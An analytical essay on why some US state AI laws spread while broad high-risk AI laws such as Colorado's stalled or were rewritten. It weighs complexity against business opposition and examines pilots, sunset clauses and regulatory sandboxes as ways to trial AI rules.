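Model laws allow a cleaner comparison because every state receives the same finished text. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members come from all 50 states, writes such laws and tries to get as many states as possible to pass them. *Linking policy design and policy diffusion to advance both theories* (2025) examines 84 of these laws.

The study measured the complexity of model laws in two ways. Researchers coded five design elements of each law by hand, following a theory of how each element should contribute to complexity, and developed a new method for measuring complexity from the text. They then tested how the design elements related to the complexity of the wording, and whether complexity predicted adoption.

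States were less likely to adopt the more complex of the 84 laws, and slower to do so, although the strength of the relationship depended on how the researchers measured complexity. The effect is therefore hard to quantify. If the researchers had used only one of their measures, they could have reported a noticeably stronger or weaker effect from the same data.

The sample largely avoids pro-innovation bias because the Commission publishes each model law before any state has adopted it, so researchers can count failures as well as successes. States also have little drafting left to do, since the text is already written. If complexity still slows adoption, it is more likely because legislators struggle to understand the law, doubt its effects or expect it to be hard to carry out.

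Model laws go through more preparation than AI bills. According to LegiSource's *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (2015), the Uniform Law Commission generally spends at least four years on each one. It studies a proposal for at least a year, a committee drafts and redrafts it for another year or two, and the full Commission considers it at two or more annual meetings. This process presumably removes many confusing passages and settles some objections in advance. Complexity might therefore hinder an AI bill more when a sponsor writes it in a few months without such preparation.

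The Commission also wants its laws to pass, so it has a reason to keep them simple where it can. The laws that remain complex may deal with subjects that are difficult for other reasons, such as a conflict between two industries. Part of the apparent effect of complexity would then be due to the conflict.

Insurance offers a second test because states regulate it themselves and their commissioners' national association issues model laws. Alexander, Grace and Luo (2025), in *The market for model laws*, studied 197 of these laws and found that states were more likely to adopt the less complex ones. They found no significant effects for various internal characteristics of the states, but states did follow their neighbors and others with similar ideologies.

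States were more likely to adopt simpler model laws even though every state already has specialist insurance regulators who can explain and enforce complex ones, which strengthens the evidence that complexity slows adoption. States were also more likely to adopt model laws that the association required for accreditation, that it had recently amended, or that differed from the laws they already had. The last result seems to conflict with the idea that compatible policies spread faster, but a model law that repeats existing law gives a legislature little reason to act.

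### Which kind of complexity the evidence concerns

Complexity probably reduces adoption on average, given the two studies of model laws and the expert ratings of crime policies in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*. The size of the effect is much less certain, and Mallinson's estimate was compatible with no effect.

The evidence is strongest for the complexity of a law's design and wording. Mallinson's classification by subject area comes closer to measuring technical difficulty, but its results are weaker, perhaps because the classification is so crude. The effects of administrative burden and the number of regulated parties are harder to assess because both probably tend to rise with a law's length. States that seem to avoid long laws may be avoiding the cost of enforcement or the anger of many industries.

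None of these studies measured the effect of complexity on AI laws, but comparing how different AI rules spread could help test it. If technical subjects put legislators off, chatbot rules should spread faster than frontier disclosure duties. If the number of regulated companies matters more, the frontier duties should spread faster because they cover fewer companies. In either case, shortening a high-risk AI law would not speed its adoption unless the shorter version also required less expertise from legislators or covered fewer businesses.

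## Why did broad laws on high-risk AI stall in US states while narrower ones spread?

Colorado took four weeks to pass the first broad state law on high-risk AI, then replaced it before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Senate received SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024. Both chambers gave final approval on May 8, the House by 41 to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17.

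Complexity did not delay this first adoption, perhaps because the sponsors had a text to work from. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Senator Robert Rodriguez, a main sponsor, said a Connecticut bill had influenced his. That fits the argument that copying saves the most time on complicated bills. But Connecticut's bill failed that spring, reportedly after the state's governor threatened a veto. Colorado's borrowing was therefore not policy diffusion under Strang's definition, because no government had yet adopted anything that could change Colorado's chances of adopting its law.

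Colorado Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the state's AI law when he signed it. He warned legislators in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation, and told reporters that the February 2026 start date left time to improve the law.

### The duties Colorado dropped

The first law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It put duties on developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. These duties mainly concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of their age, race, disability or similar characteristics, whether intended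 or not.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers nearly the same decisions but leaves out legal services. It mostly regulates what businesses must tell people.

| Duty in SB 24-205 | Who had it | In SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
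| Publish a summary of high-risk systems and how the business manages their risks | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk management program | Deployers | Dropped |
| Assess each system's impact every year and after major changes | Deployers | Dropped |
| Check each system for discrimination every year | Deployers | Dropped |
| Give deployers documents on a system's uses, training data and limitations | Developers | Kept, in less detail |
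| Tell people before using a system to help decide about them | Deployers | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain unfavorable decisions, and offer correction of data and human review | Deployers | Kept, with 30 days to explain and review only where "commercially reasonable" |

The first law exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program, the impact assessments and the public summary. It also required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a summary of the new law, does not list this disclosure duty.

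Under Colorado's first law, a hotel chain that used software to rank job applicants would have had to write a risk management policy, assess the software every year, look for signs of discrimination and report any it found. Under the second, the chain can post a notice on its jobs page, but it must explain rejections that the software influenced, and applicants can ask a trained person to reconsider. This means less preparation but more work for each applicant. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) warns that some of the remaining duties may be harder to put into practice than the ones Colorado dropped.

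The new text is not obviously simpler, either. The first law defined 12 terms and the second defines 17. Instead of working out whether software is a "substantial factor" in a decision, businesses must now work out whether it "materially influences" one, which means that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The attorney general is still writing rules on what counts as material influence. In October 2026, technology and banking groups were among those asking him to reconsider his draft, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

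### Two years of objections

Businesses began to oppose the first law before Polis signed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged him to veto it. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that the definition of AI could cover all software and that nobody understood how the requirements would work in practice. A week after the signing, groups representing thousands of companies wrote in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that the legislature had not addressed most of their concerns.

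The law also had some industry support. Workday, a large human resources software company, congratulated Polis and hoped that other states would follow. A company that sells to employers nationwide may prefer one demanding rule shared by many states over a different rule in each.

Legislators failed to agree on changes to the law in their 2025 regular session. Polis then put it on the agenda of a special session in August. That session ended after six days, with legislators postponing the law from February to June 30, 2026 (The Colorado Sun, 2025). In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A federal magistrate judge temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing it, at the request of both xAI and the state (*Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules*, Colorado Politics, 2026).

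The replacement bill reached the Senate on May 1, 2026, two months before the first law would have taken effect. It drew on the recommendations of a working group that Polis had convened the previous fall, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. Its main duties start on January 1, 2027, although the court order also delays their enforcement.

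These margins are weak evidence of how popular the new duties are, because the bill also removed a stricter law. That gave even legislators who wanted no AI regulation a reason to vote for it.

The usual yes-or-no measure of adoption would count Colorado as an adopter in 2024 and might never show that the state dropped most of the law's duties two years later.

### Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

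Among the bills that reached a governor, Virginia's HB 2094 was the most similar to Colorado's law. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination (Levi and Ridgway 2025, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*). The bill was considered friendlier to business than Colorado's law, according to Davis Polk, but it only narrowly passed both chambers in February 2025.

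Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24. In a statement quoted by The National Law Review, he objected to the bill's "rigid framework" and to the burden on small firms without large legal departments. He also argued that existing laws dealt with discrimination and misuse of data. Mondaq put AI developers' compliance costs at nearly $30 million.

On the same day, Youngkin signed HB 2124, which extends the law of libel and slander to AI-generated content (Transparency Coalition, *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another*, 2025). Delegate Michelle Maldonado sponsored both bills. The sponsor, the governor's views and the party in power were the same for both, so none of these alone can explain the different outcomes. But the bills differed in almost everything else, including length, cost and the number of businesses they affected.

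In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney's broad bill failed in 2024, and another version failed in 2025. He then worked on a new bill, SB 5, with Governor Ned Lamont and the attorney general (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026), and Lamont signed it in spring 2026. SB 5's rules on automated decisions apply only to employment, one of many areas that Colorado's law covered. Employers have to tell workers and applicants about AI tools that they deploy from October 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate*, 2026). Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that these rules require no risk assessments or internal governance and do not mention algorithmic discrimination.

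Each part of SB 5 is narrow, but the law as a whole is still long and varied. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* lists rules on AI companions, on labeling the origin of AI-generated content and on online platforms that minors use, and calls the act one of the most comprehensive state AI laws.

Texas narrowed its bill before passing it. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first version, in late 2024, resembled Colorado's law, with a duty of care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. In March 2025 he introduced a replacement, HB 149, which mainly bans a few harmful uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. It still prohibits discrimination, but only if intentional, and a system's unequal effects are not enough to prove intent. A business that never meant to discriminate therefore has much less to check. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June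 2025.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a move away from "comprehensive" frameworks and toward rules on specific harms. Morrison Foerster (2026) says Colorado's law remains unusual even after the rewrite because it still covers many kinds of decisions and applies to both developers and deployers.

### Short laws on deepfakes

Texas also passed one of the first laws on election deepfakes, in 2019. Its central provision is a single sentence that makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A second sentence defines a deepfake video. Businesses that don't make and spread such videos have no forms to fill in or software to assess, and prosecutors can enforce the law without a new agency.

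California passed an election deepfake law the same year, but almost no other state followed until 2023. By the end of 2025, more than half the states had one, and a large majority had a law on sexual deepfakes. Among states without an election deepfake law, the share adopting one each year rose from close to zero in 2020–2022 to more than 20% in 2023–2025.

The history of election deepfake laws suggests that it may be too early to conclude that high-risk AI laws won't spread. Three years after the first deepfake laws, they also seemed to have stalled. Those early laws were already short, so simplicity alone can't explain why other states waited until 2023. By then, image and voice generators had made convincing fakes cheap to produce, and the public had seen many of them.

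Bills show more fully what legislators wanted to regulate. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) sorted bills on AI and automated decisions into topics, using software that groups texts by the words they tend to share. The table gives their counts for January 2023 to mid-April 2025. A bill can belong to more than one topic, and the last column includes Washington, D.C.

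| Topic | State bills | Bills in Congress | States with a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 497 | 45 | 51 |
| AI task forces | 409 | 122 | 47 |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 288 | 31 | 37 |
| Education | 277 | 58 | 41 |
| Health | 170 | 19 | 33 |
| Law enforcement | 133 | 11 | 32 |
| Social media safety | 96 | 10 | 24 |

The first topic includes most deepfake bills, and the third includes bills like Colorado's, along with some narrower ones. State legislators introduced less than twice as many bills on the first topic as on the third, but the gap in enacted laws is much wider. Most of the difference between the number of deepfake laws and high-risk AI laws must therefore arise after legislators introduce the bills.

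### Whose wording the bills used

In a January 2026 report, the same researchers checked the 1,804 bills for language borrowed from three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from Workday. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of state legislators and businesses.

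Their software split every text into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. It then scored the similarity of pairs of sentences from 0 to 100%, based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. The sentence "A deployer shall notify each applicant before using the system to make a decision" would score about 90% if a legislator changed "applicant" to "consumer". A bill counted as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more.

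| Model bill | Highly similar bills | Where legislators introduced them |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 12 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 9 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah (1 each) |

The closest match was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its section on data security. The number of bills similar to Workday's model peaked at five in 2024 and fell to one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the fall.

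No Colorado bill matched any of the three models. Yet Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun that SB 24-205 originated in a human resources company's model bill. Workday said it had talked to legislators in Connecticut but not in Colorado. Reporters at *The Record* had found similarities between Workday's model and Connecticut's SB 2, but that bill fell below the researchers' threshold for a match. The ideas could still have passed from Workday to Connecticut and then to Colorado as legislators changed the wording. That would fit Hansen and Jansa's finding that states rewrite complex policies more than simple ones.

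The method may also miss borrowing in long bills. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, which may include many amendments. They also cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around certain keywords, keeping 23% of the text on average. SB 24-205 is 19 printed pages long, so they probably shortened it too. Shortening the longest bills will tend to make copying look less common among complicated laws, even if it isn't. Because the researchers compared bills only with the three models, their results don't show how often one state copied another.

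### Complexity or opposition?

The governors who rejected or regretted these laws often blamed complexity. Polis said Colorado's law created a "complex compliance regime" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). But complexity is also a convenient objection to a law that powerful businesses dislike. Deepfake laws had advantages besides simplicity. The harms they address are vivid, few people will publicly defend fake sexual images, and the laws cost most businesses nothing.

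Broad AI bills seem to have stalled more because of opposition than because their complexity confused legislators. The legislatures of Colorado and Virginia passed such bills, and the resistance came from governors and from businesses that expected to bear the costs. In Connecticut, too, the reported obstacle was a veto threat. However, these bills are well known because they got so far. Many of the 288 state bills on consumer protection and system regulation did not advance, and some of those may have failed because committee members couldn't understand them.

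The rewritten laws help separate the four kinds of complexity. Colorado's second law has more definitions than its first and still covers many industries, and Connecticut's SB 5 covers a long list of subjects, so an intricate text or a large number of regulated businesses was not enough to stop a bill. Both states left out requirements to continually assess systems and manage their risks. The burden of compliance therefore seems to be the kind of complexity that mattered most, but it is also the hardest to distinguish from cost, since every required assessment takes staff time and money.

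More states have passed laws on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes. Complexity is unlikely to explain the difference, since both kinds of law are short and bind anyone who makes or spreads the material. Sexual deepfake laws have probably spread further because the victims are identifiable, and many are teenagers, while rules on political speech raise harder constitutional questions.

A better test would use laws that are simple but place a heavy burden on businesses, or complicated laws that place a light one. In 2024, Illinois passed a short amendment to its Human Rights Act that bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it. The amendment is easy to read but exposes a great many employers to legal claims. Laws like this should spread much faster than Colorado's first law did if complexity is the main obstacle, but should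 also stall if the main obstacle is business opposition. Colorado's second law allows the opposite test because another state could copy its 17 definitions without imposing the assessments that businesses fought.

Researchers could also use lobbying records to check whether, among bills of similar length and complexity, those with more registered opponents failed more often. To test whether vivid harms matter, they could study what states do after a scandal, for example if widely used hiring software were found to have rejected thousands of qualified older applicants. If several states then passed broad laws that still included the old assessments, complexity would seem a much smaller obstacle than it does now.

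## Does it help if a government can try an AI rule before committing to it?

A delayed start, like that of Colorado's first AI law, is one of five common ways to make a law less of a commitment. Legislators can also run a pilot, attach a sunset clause, create a regulatory sandbox, or start with a voluntary code and make it binding later.

A pilot is a temporary program that tests an idea, usually followed by a report to the legislature. A sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires unless legislators pass another bill. According to Capitol Weekly's *Pilot projects and sunset dates in California legislation*, that date is usually one to five years away, and pilots almost always have a sunset date. In a regulatory sandbox, officials relax an existing rule for a limited time and under agreed conditions so that a company can test a product.

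| Device | What officials try out | What they can undo | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A new rule or program, often in a few places | The whole program | The legislature, from the final report |
| Sunset clause | A new rule, on everyone it covers | The whole rule, by doing nothing | Anyone who studies the rule before it expires |
| Regulatory sandbox | A company's product, with an old rule relaxed | The company's exemption | The regulator and the company |
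| Delayed or phased duties | Only the duties that start early | Later duties, before anyone has complied with them | Regulators and companies, from the early duties |
| Voluntary code made binding later | Duties that willing companies accept | Any part of the code, before it becomes law | Those companies, and officials if the companies report to them |

Sandboxes usually test what happens when a state stops enforcing some of its old rules, such as the laws on who may prescribe medicine. They rarely test new AI rules, so a successful sandbox could speed the repeal of an old rule without showing whether a new duty on AI developers would work.

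A government learns even less about a rule by delaying its start. No business ever had to comply with Colorado's first law, so the two-year wait produced no evidence on whether its yearly assessments would reduce discrimination.

A law with a sunset clause takes effect but expires on a set date unless its supporters win a majority to keep it. An ordinary law stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it. Utah's 2024 AI act had an expiry date, which legislators extended in 2025.

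### Making mistakes cheaper

The main argument for trials is that they reduce the cost of adopting a bad rule. Suppose legislators think a rule has a chance *p* of working. If it works, it brings a benefit *B* each year, and if it doesn't, it costs *C* each year. Over *T* years, a permanent rule is worth, on average,

*T* × (*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*)

If legislators can instead try the rule for *t* years and keep it only if it works, it is worth

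*pTB* − (1 − *p*)*tC*

Suppose an AI rule has a 40% chance of working, and that over ten years it gains 1 a year if it works and loses 1 a year if it fails. Adopting it permanently has an expected value of −2. Adopting it for a two-year trial, and dropping it if it fails, has an expected value of 2.8. A legislator who would vote against the permanent rule should therefore vote for the trial. This fits Makse and Volden's finding that states adopted crime policies faster when they could try them out in a limited way.

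The calculation assumes that the trial shows whether the rule works and that legislators end the rule if it doesn't. If they always renew it, perhaps because a new agency now depends on it, the rule's value falls back to −2. A sunset clause can still help a bill pass in that case, because legislators also use these clauses as a compromise on controversial bills. Opponents may accept a law they dislike if they expect another chance to defeat it.

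Voters' attitudes might explain why governments don't run more trials. People could find it unfair to treat some citizens or companies differently, or think that a politician who proposes an experiment doesn't know what to do. Dur, Non and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* with a representative survey of 2,114 Dutch voters. Each voter read four of six scenarios and rated three options in each. In one scenario, a minister could increase tax monitoring of all large companies, of none, or of a random selection that would then be compared with the rest.

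Most voters approved of the experiment in five of the six scenarios, and in four it was more popular than either adopting the policy or rejecting it. Sixty percent said it would be good if one of their favorite parties wanted many more experiments, and 15% said it would be bad. About a third of voters worried about unfairness, and similar numbers worried about consent, delay and whether the results would apply elsewhere. Doubts about how much anyone could learn from an experiment predicted opposition most strongly.

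Dur and colleagues also surveyed 126 Dutch politicians and told a random half of them about the voters' views before asking for their own. Politicians who had underestimated voters' support for experiments became more favorable after learning of it, but they were not significantly more likely to say they would push for experiments. Left-wing parties were overrepresented among those who replied.

Fear of how voters will react therefore seems a poor reason to avoid trials. But voters supported experiments most when they had no strong opinion about the policy itself, so a trial may win support much more easily for an obscure reporting duty than for a bill that already divides the public. The survey was also about randomized experiments, which are much more informative than a law with an expiry date.

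### China's 633 experiments

Trials can also delay a lasting rule, and their results can mislead. The best evidence on both problems comes from China, where central ministries often try a policy in selected places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. Typically, a ministry publishes guidelines and chooses provinces, which choose cities or counties to take part. More places may join in later rounds. If the results disappoint, the experiment usually stops expanding, with no announcement that it failed.

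The experiments lasted 2.25 years on average, and 53.9% led to national policies. Some took much longer to do so. China began testing carbon emission trading in seven cities and provinces in 2011 and extended it nationwide only in 2021. These figures don't show whether experiments speed adoption overall, because the study has no comparison group of policies adopted without experiments and because the ministries had selected ideas they already considered promising.

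In 80.7% of these experiments, the participating places were richer on average than those left out, although official guidance called for a representative selection. Politics explains nearly half of this bias. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion took part in more experiments. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, the ministry assigned that province 28.8% more experiments.

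Local officials also tried harder during a trial. Counties spent about 5% more than usual in the policy area being tested, but spending did not rise this way when the policy reached the rest of the country. A successful trial helped a local leader's career, so leaders had a reason to make it succeed whether or not the policy was good.

The central government did not fully correct for any of this. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received unexpected income from land sales, unrelated to the policy, during an experiment. If a county's land income doubled in a year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Once policies went national, their effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller outside the test sites.

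So trials can speed the adoption of policies that work less well than they appear to. American states have no central ministry to choose the sites, and Wang and Yang cite research finding little of this bias toward richer places among the states that lead in adopting new policies. But politicians could still have an incentive to produce a success wherever their reputation depends on a pilot. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, found that other places' adoption of a Chinese policy fell by about 40% once the local leader who had introduced it left office. If the policy had spread only because of its results, the leader's departure should have mattered much less.

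### Which results persuade officials

A biased trial would do less harm if officials could recognize one. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, tested whether they can at Harvard's People Lab, with 1,713 people who work for US cities and counties. Participants compared pairs of invented programs on housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing and chose which to recommend, if either. A table described each program's results, cost, political support and other features, which a computer varied at random.

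| Change in the description | Rise in the chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favorable political conditions instead of unfavorable | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | 3.2 |
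| Randomized experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (not significant) |

Officials found a large effect about equally persuasive whether it came from a randomized experiment or a few group discussions. They also rated studies with large effects as more credible, even though the tables gave no extra reason to trust them. If a pilot ran in a rich county with unusually diligent officials, its inflated results would therefore make it more persuasive.

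Spohn and colleagues asked some participants which program they would pilot and others which they would implement. The results were the same for both groups. This counts against the theory that trials make officials bolder, because someone who sees a pilot as a low-cost way to find out what works should care less about proof beforehand. However, the choices were hypothetical, and only 0.7% of the people invited took part. Few of the participants were elected, so state legislators may think differently.

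### Driverless cars

States have already used trials to regulate one kind of AI. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed autonomous vehicle laws from 2010 to 2023 and found that 18 states had authorized tests on public roads. Many of these laws require a human driver who can take control. As early as 2012, California required manufacturers to get a special permit before testing.

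Some states issued permits for testing driverless vehicles before authorizing their general use, but others did not. California's testing rules took effect in 2014, four years before its rules for public use. Florida and Michigan also began with testing laws, in 2012 and 2013, and opened their roads more widely in 2016. In 2017, Texas and Georgia authorized driverless operation without first passing a separate testing law.

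Texas and Georgia may have skipped this stage because other states had already done the testing. If so, one state's trial can speed adoption elsewhere. But they may also have wanted to attract companies that disliked California's permits, and in that case the earlier trials mattered less than the chance to offer easier terms.

A temporary testing law can also stay temporary for a long time. New York let its transportation department test technology that lets vehicles travel unusually close together, and legislators later postponed the law's expiry instead of making the law permanent.

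### Sandboxes in Utah, Texas and Europe

Utah has the most active state sandbox for AI. In May 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a company and its regulator to change how a particular rule applies during a test. The company must obey all other laws, and the office audits it during the agreement.

The first agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which uses AI to help diagnose dental conditions (Mondaq's *Utah Approves AI For Prescription Refill Process*). A third company, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions in December 2025. In October 2026, Utah announced agreements with Expect Fitness, which drafts plans for pelvic physical therapy; August AI, which renews prescriptions; and Nolla Health, which treats acne. That brought the total to six companies in about two and a half years. According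 to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, each new agreement lasts 12 months, and two large health systems have signed framework agreements that let them propose their own pilots.

Doctronic's pilot is an example of a staged trial. Clinicians check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, after which the software can approve renewals itself, subject to later audits (Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*). The first stage can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If clinicians found no serious errors in those 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level, or 120 in 10,000 renewals.

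Utah has already changed how it runs these trials. Members of the state's medical licensing board criticized the office for starting the Doctronic pilot without their input, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The newer prescription pilot has clearer liability rules and an outside evaluator, and it sorts drugs by risk.

The companies in Utah's sandbox volunteered, and they know the state is watching and can decline to renew their agreements. This gives them a strong reason to be more careful than a competitor would be once the rule changed for everyone. The products are also atypical of medical AI. Zach Boyd, the office's director, described acne as "comparatively low risk". Starting with low-risk cases protects patients, but regulators can learn little from success with acne about whether to relax the same rules for cancer treatment.

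Texas opened a sandbox for private companies in January 2026, under the same law that bans certain harmful uses of AI. Companies can test systems for up to 36 months but must send the state quarterly reports, which Ogletree, an employment law firm, considers a meaningful burden. In August 2026, the state had still not appointed the council meant to advise on the program. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* describes a separate sandbox for the state's own use of AI, with six agencies in its early stages.

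The EU's AI Act requires every member country to set up at least one AI sandbox, originally by August 2, 2026. Spain started early with a 2023 decree that let companies practice meeting the act's requirements for high-risk systems before those requirements became binding. In 2025, it chose 12 systems to take part. Spain's sandbox comes much closer to testing a new AI rule than Utah's program does, because officials can see which duties companies misunderstand and how much work each duty takes.

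Developers can use a long enough trial to avoid regulation. Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the health care law firm Hooper Lundy. Many AI products would be obsolete before their waivers ended.

### Why frontier rules are hard to pilot

A state can allow driverless cars in one county and compare the accidents there with those in the next, but it can't test a safety rule for a frontier model this way. The developer trains the model once and releases the same version almost everywhere, so any safety tests it runs to satisfy California also protect people in Ohio. Ohio would then look just as safe as California, even if the rule had prevented a disaster.

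Comparing developers instead of places doesn't help much, because there are so few of them. If five developers each have a 10% chance per year of causing the kind of serious incident a law aims to prevent, and the law does nothing, there is a 35% chance of no incidents during a two-year trial. If the law halves the risk, the chance is 60%. The trial would therefore give only weak evidence of whether the law worked, whether it ended with no incidents or one.

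A standard sandbox is also of little help here. Utah could attract medical companies by offering to waive licensing laws that stood in their way. Few comparable laws prevent a developer from releasing a new model, so a state has little to waive in return for cooperation. If a state imposed strict duties as an experiment, a developer could withhold its model there until the experiment ended, especially if the state was small.

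A government also couldn't undo some mistakes. Legislators can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, although companies won't recover the money they spent complying with it. If the rule is too weak and a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, changing the law afterward won't remove the copies people already have.

Governments can still try out the administrative parts of a frontier law. Developers' voluntary safety frameworks showed legislators in advance what companies could publish, and Illinois delayed its audit requirement until 2028, leaving time to work out how to do the audits. New York could test its 72-hour reporting duty by sending developers descriptions of invented incidents and checking whether they report the right ones on time. These drills would show within months whether companies and officials understand the duty, but not whether reporting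 makes a disaster less likely.

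## Can other governments see whether an AI safety rule works?

Other governments may be able to see that a rule exists, that people comply with it, and that it reduces harm. They can see all three with a seat belt law, because anyone can read the law, police can see who is wearing a belt, and every state counts its road deaths. Anyone can also read a frontier disclosure rule and check whether a developer has posted a safety framework. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer's staff follow the framework, and they have almost no way to tell whether it has prevented a disaster.

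The first states to copy California's SB 53 had little more than its text to judge it by. New York agreed to its own version before SB 53 took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness. It had then been in force for about a month. Illinois passed its law later that year, before California's first official summary of incidents was due.

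### States that copy success and drop failures

Governments learn from results when they can see them. Gilardi notes that a policy can succeed by achieving its goals, by being practical to carry out, or by winning political support. In 2006, political scientist Craig Volden studied the first two kinds of success in the Children's Health Insurance Program, which helps states insure children in low-income families. States were more likely to imitate programs that had raised the share of children with insurance while keeping costs low.

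Gilardi's 2010 study of cuts to unemployment benefits in wealthy countries found that, under some circumstances, governments were more likely to imitate a policy if the politicians who had enacted it elsewhere could still win reelection. Right-wing governments responded more to the electoral consequences, and left-wing governments more to the effects of the cuts.

States also learn from failure. Volden examined pairs of states that enacted similar welfare-to-work policies between 1997 and 2002, judging success by measures such as the share of welfare recipients who found jobs. According to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, a state was more likely to abandon a policy that had failed in the other state. This happened only in states with highly professional legislatures, and much less often when the two states were far apart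 ideologically. Conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal states.

California, New York and Illinois have fairly professional legislatures and similar politics, so they should be able to learn from one another's failures. But Volden's studies covered policies that produced regular statistics, such as insurance coverage and employment, which change within a few years and which states can compare. No similar statistic exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

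A rule's political results appear much sooner than its effects on safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, and a year later he was promoting further AI safety proposals as a model for other states while preparing for a widely expected presidential run. If politicians respond mainly to political success, a rule could spread widely before anyone knows whether it makes AI safer.

### What voters know about other states' laws

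Voters can also spread a policy by asking for something they have seen in another state. A political scientist surveyed 1,123 American adults in spring 2023 to find out how much they know about other states' policies, and published the results in 2025. For each of four policies, respondents could select up to three states they believed had it. The policies covered every combination of high and low observability and complexity.

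| Policy | Easy to observe | Complex | States with the policy | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal recreational marijuana | Yes | No | 21 | 42% |
| Ban on assault weapons | Yes | Yes | 9 | 18% |
| Physician-assisted suicide | No | No | 10 | 20% |
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | No | Yes | 22 | 44% |

Respondents answered "don't know" least often about marijuana, and their answers about it were the most accurate. The other three policies had similar rates of "don't know". So respondents knew more about a policy that was both easy to observe and simple, but either feature alone made little difference.

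The answers on tuition were more accurate than those on assault weapons or assisted suicide, probably because people guessed that liberal states had a liberal policy and there were 22 correct answers. Whether a state actually offered the lower tuition had no significant effect on whether people picked it, so the greater accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict the theory.

Four policies are too few to separate the effect of observability from the effects of other things that made marijuana famous. People also searched the internet more for the two observable policies, so salience may explain part of the difference. Still, a disclosure duty for frontier AI developers is complicated and invisible in daily life, so few voters are likely to ask for one because another state has it.

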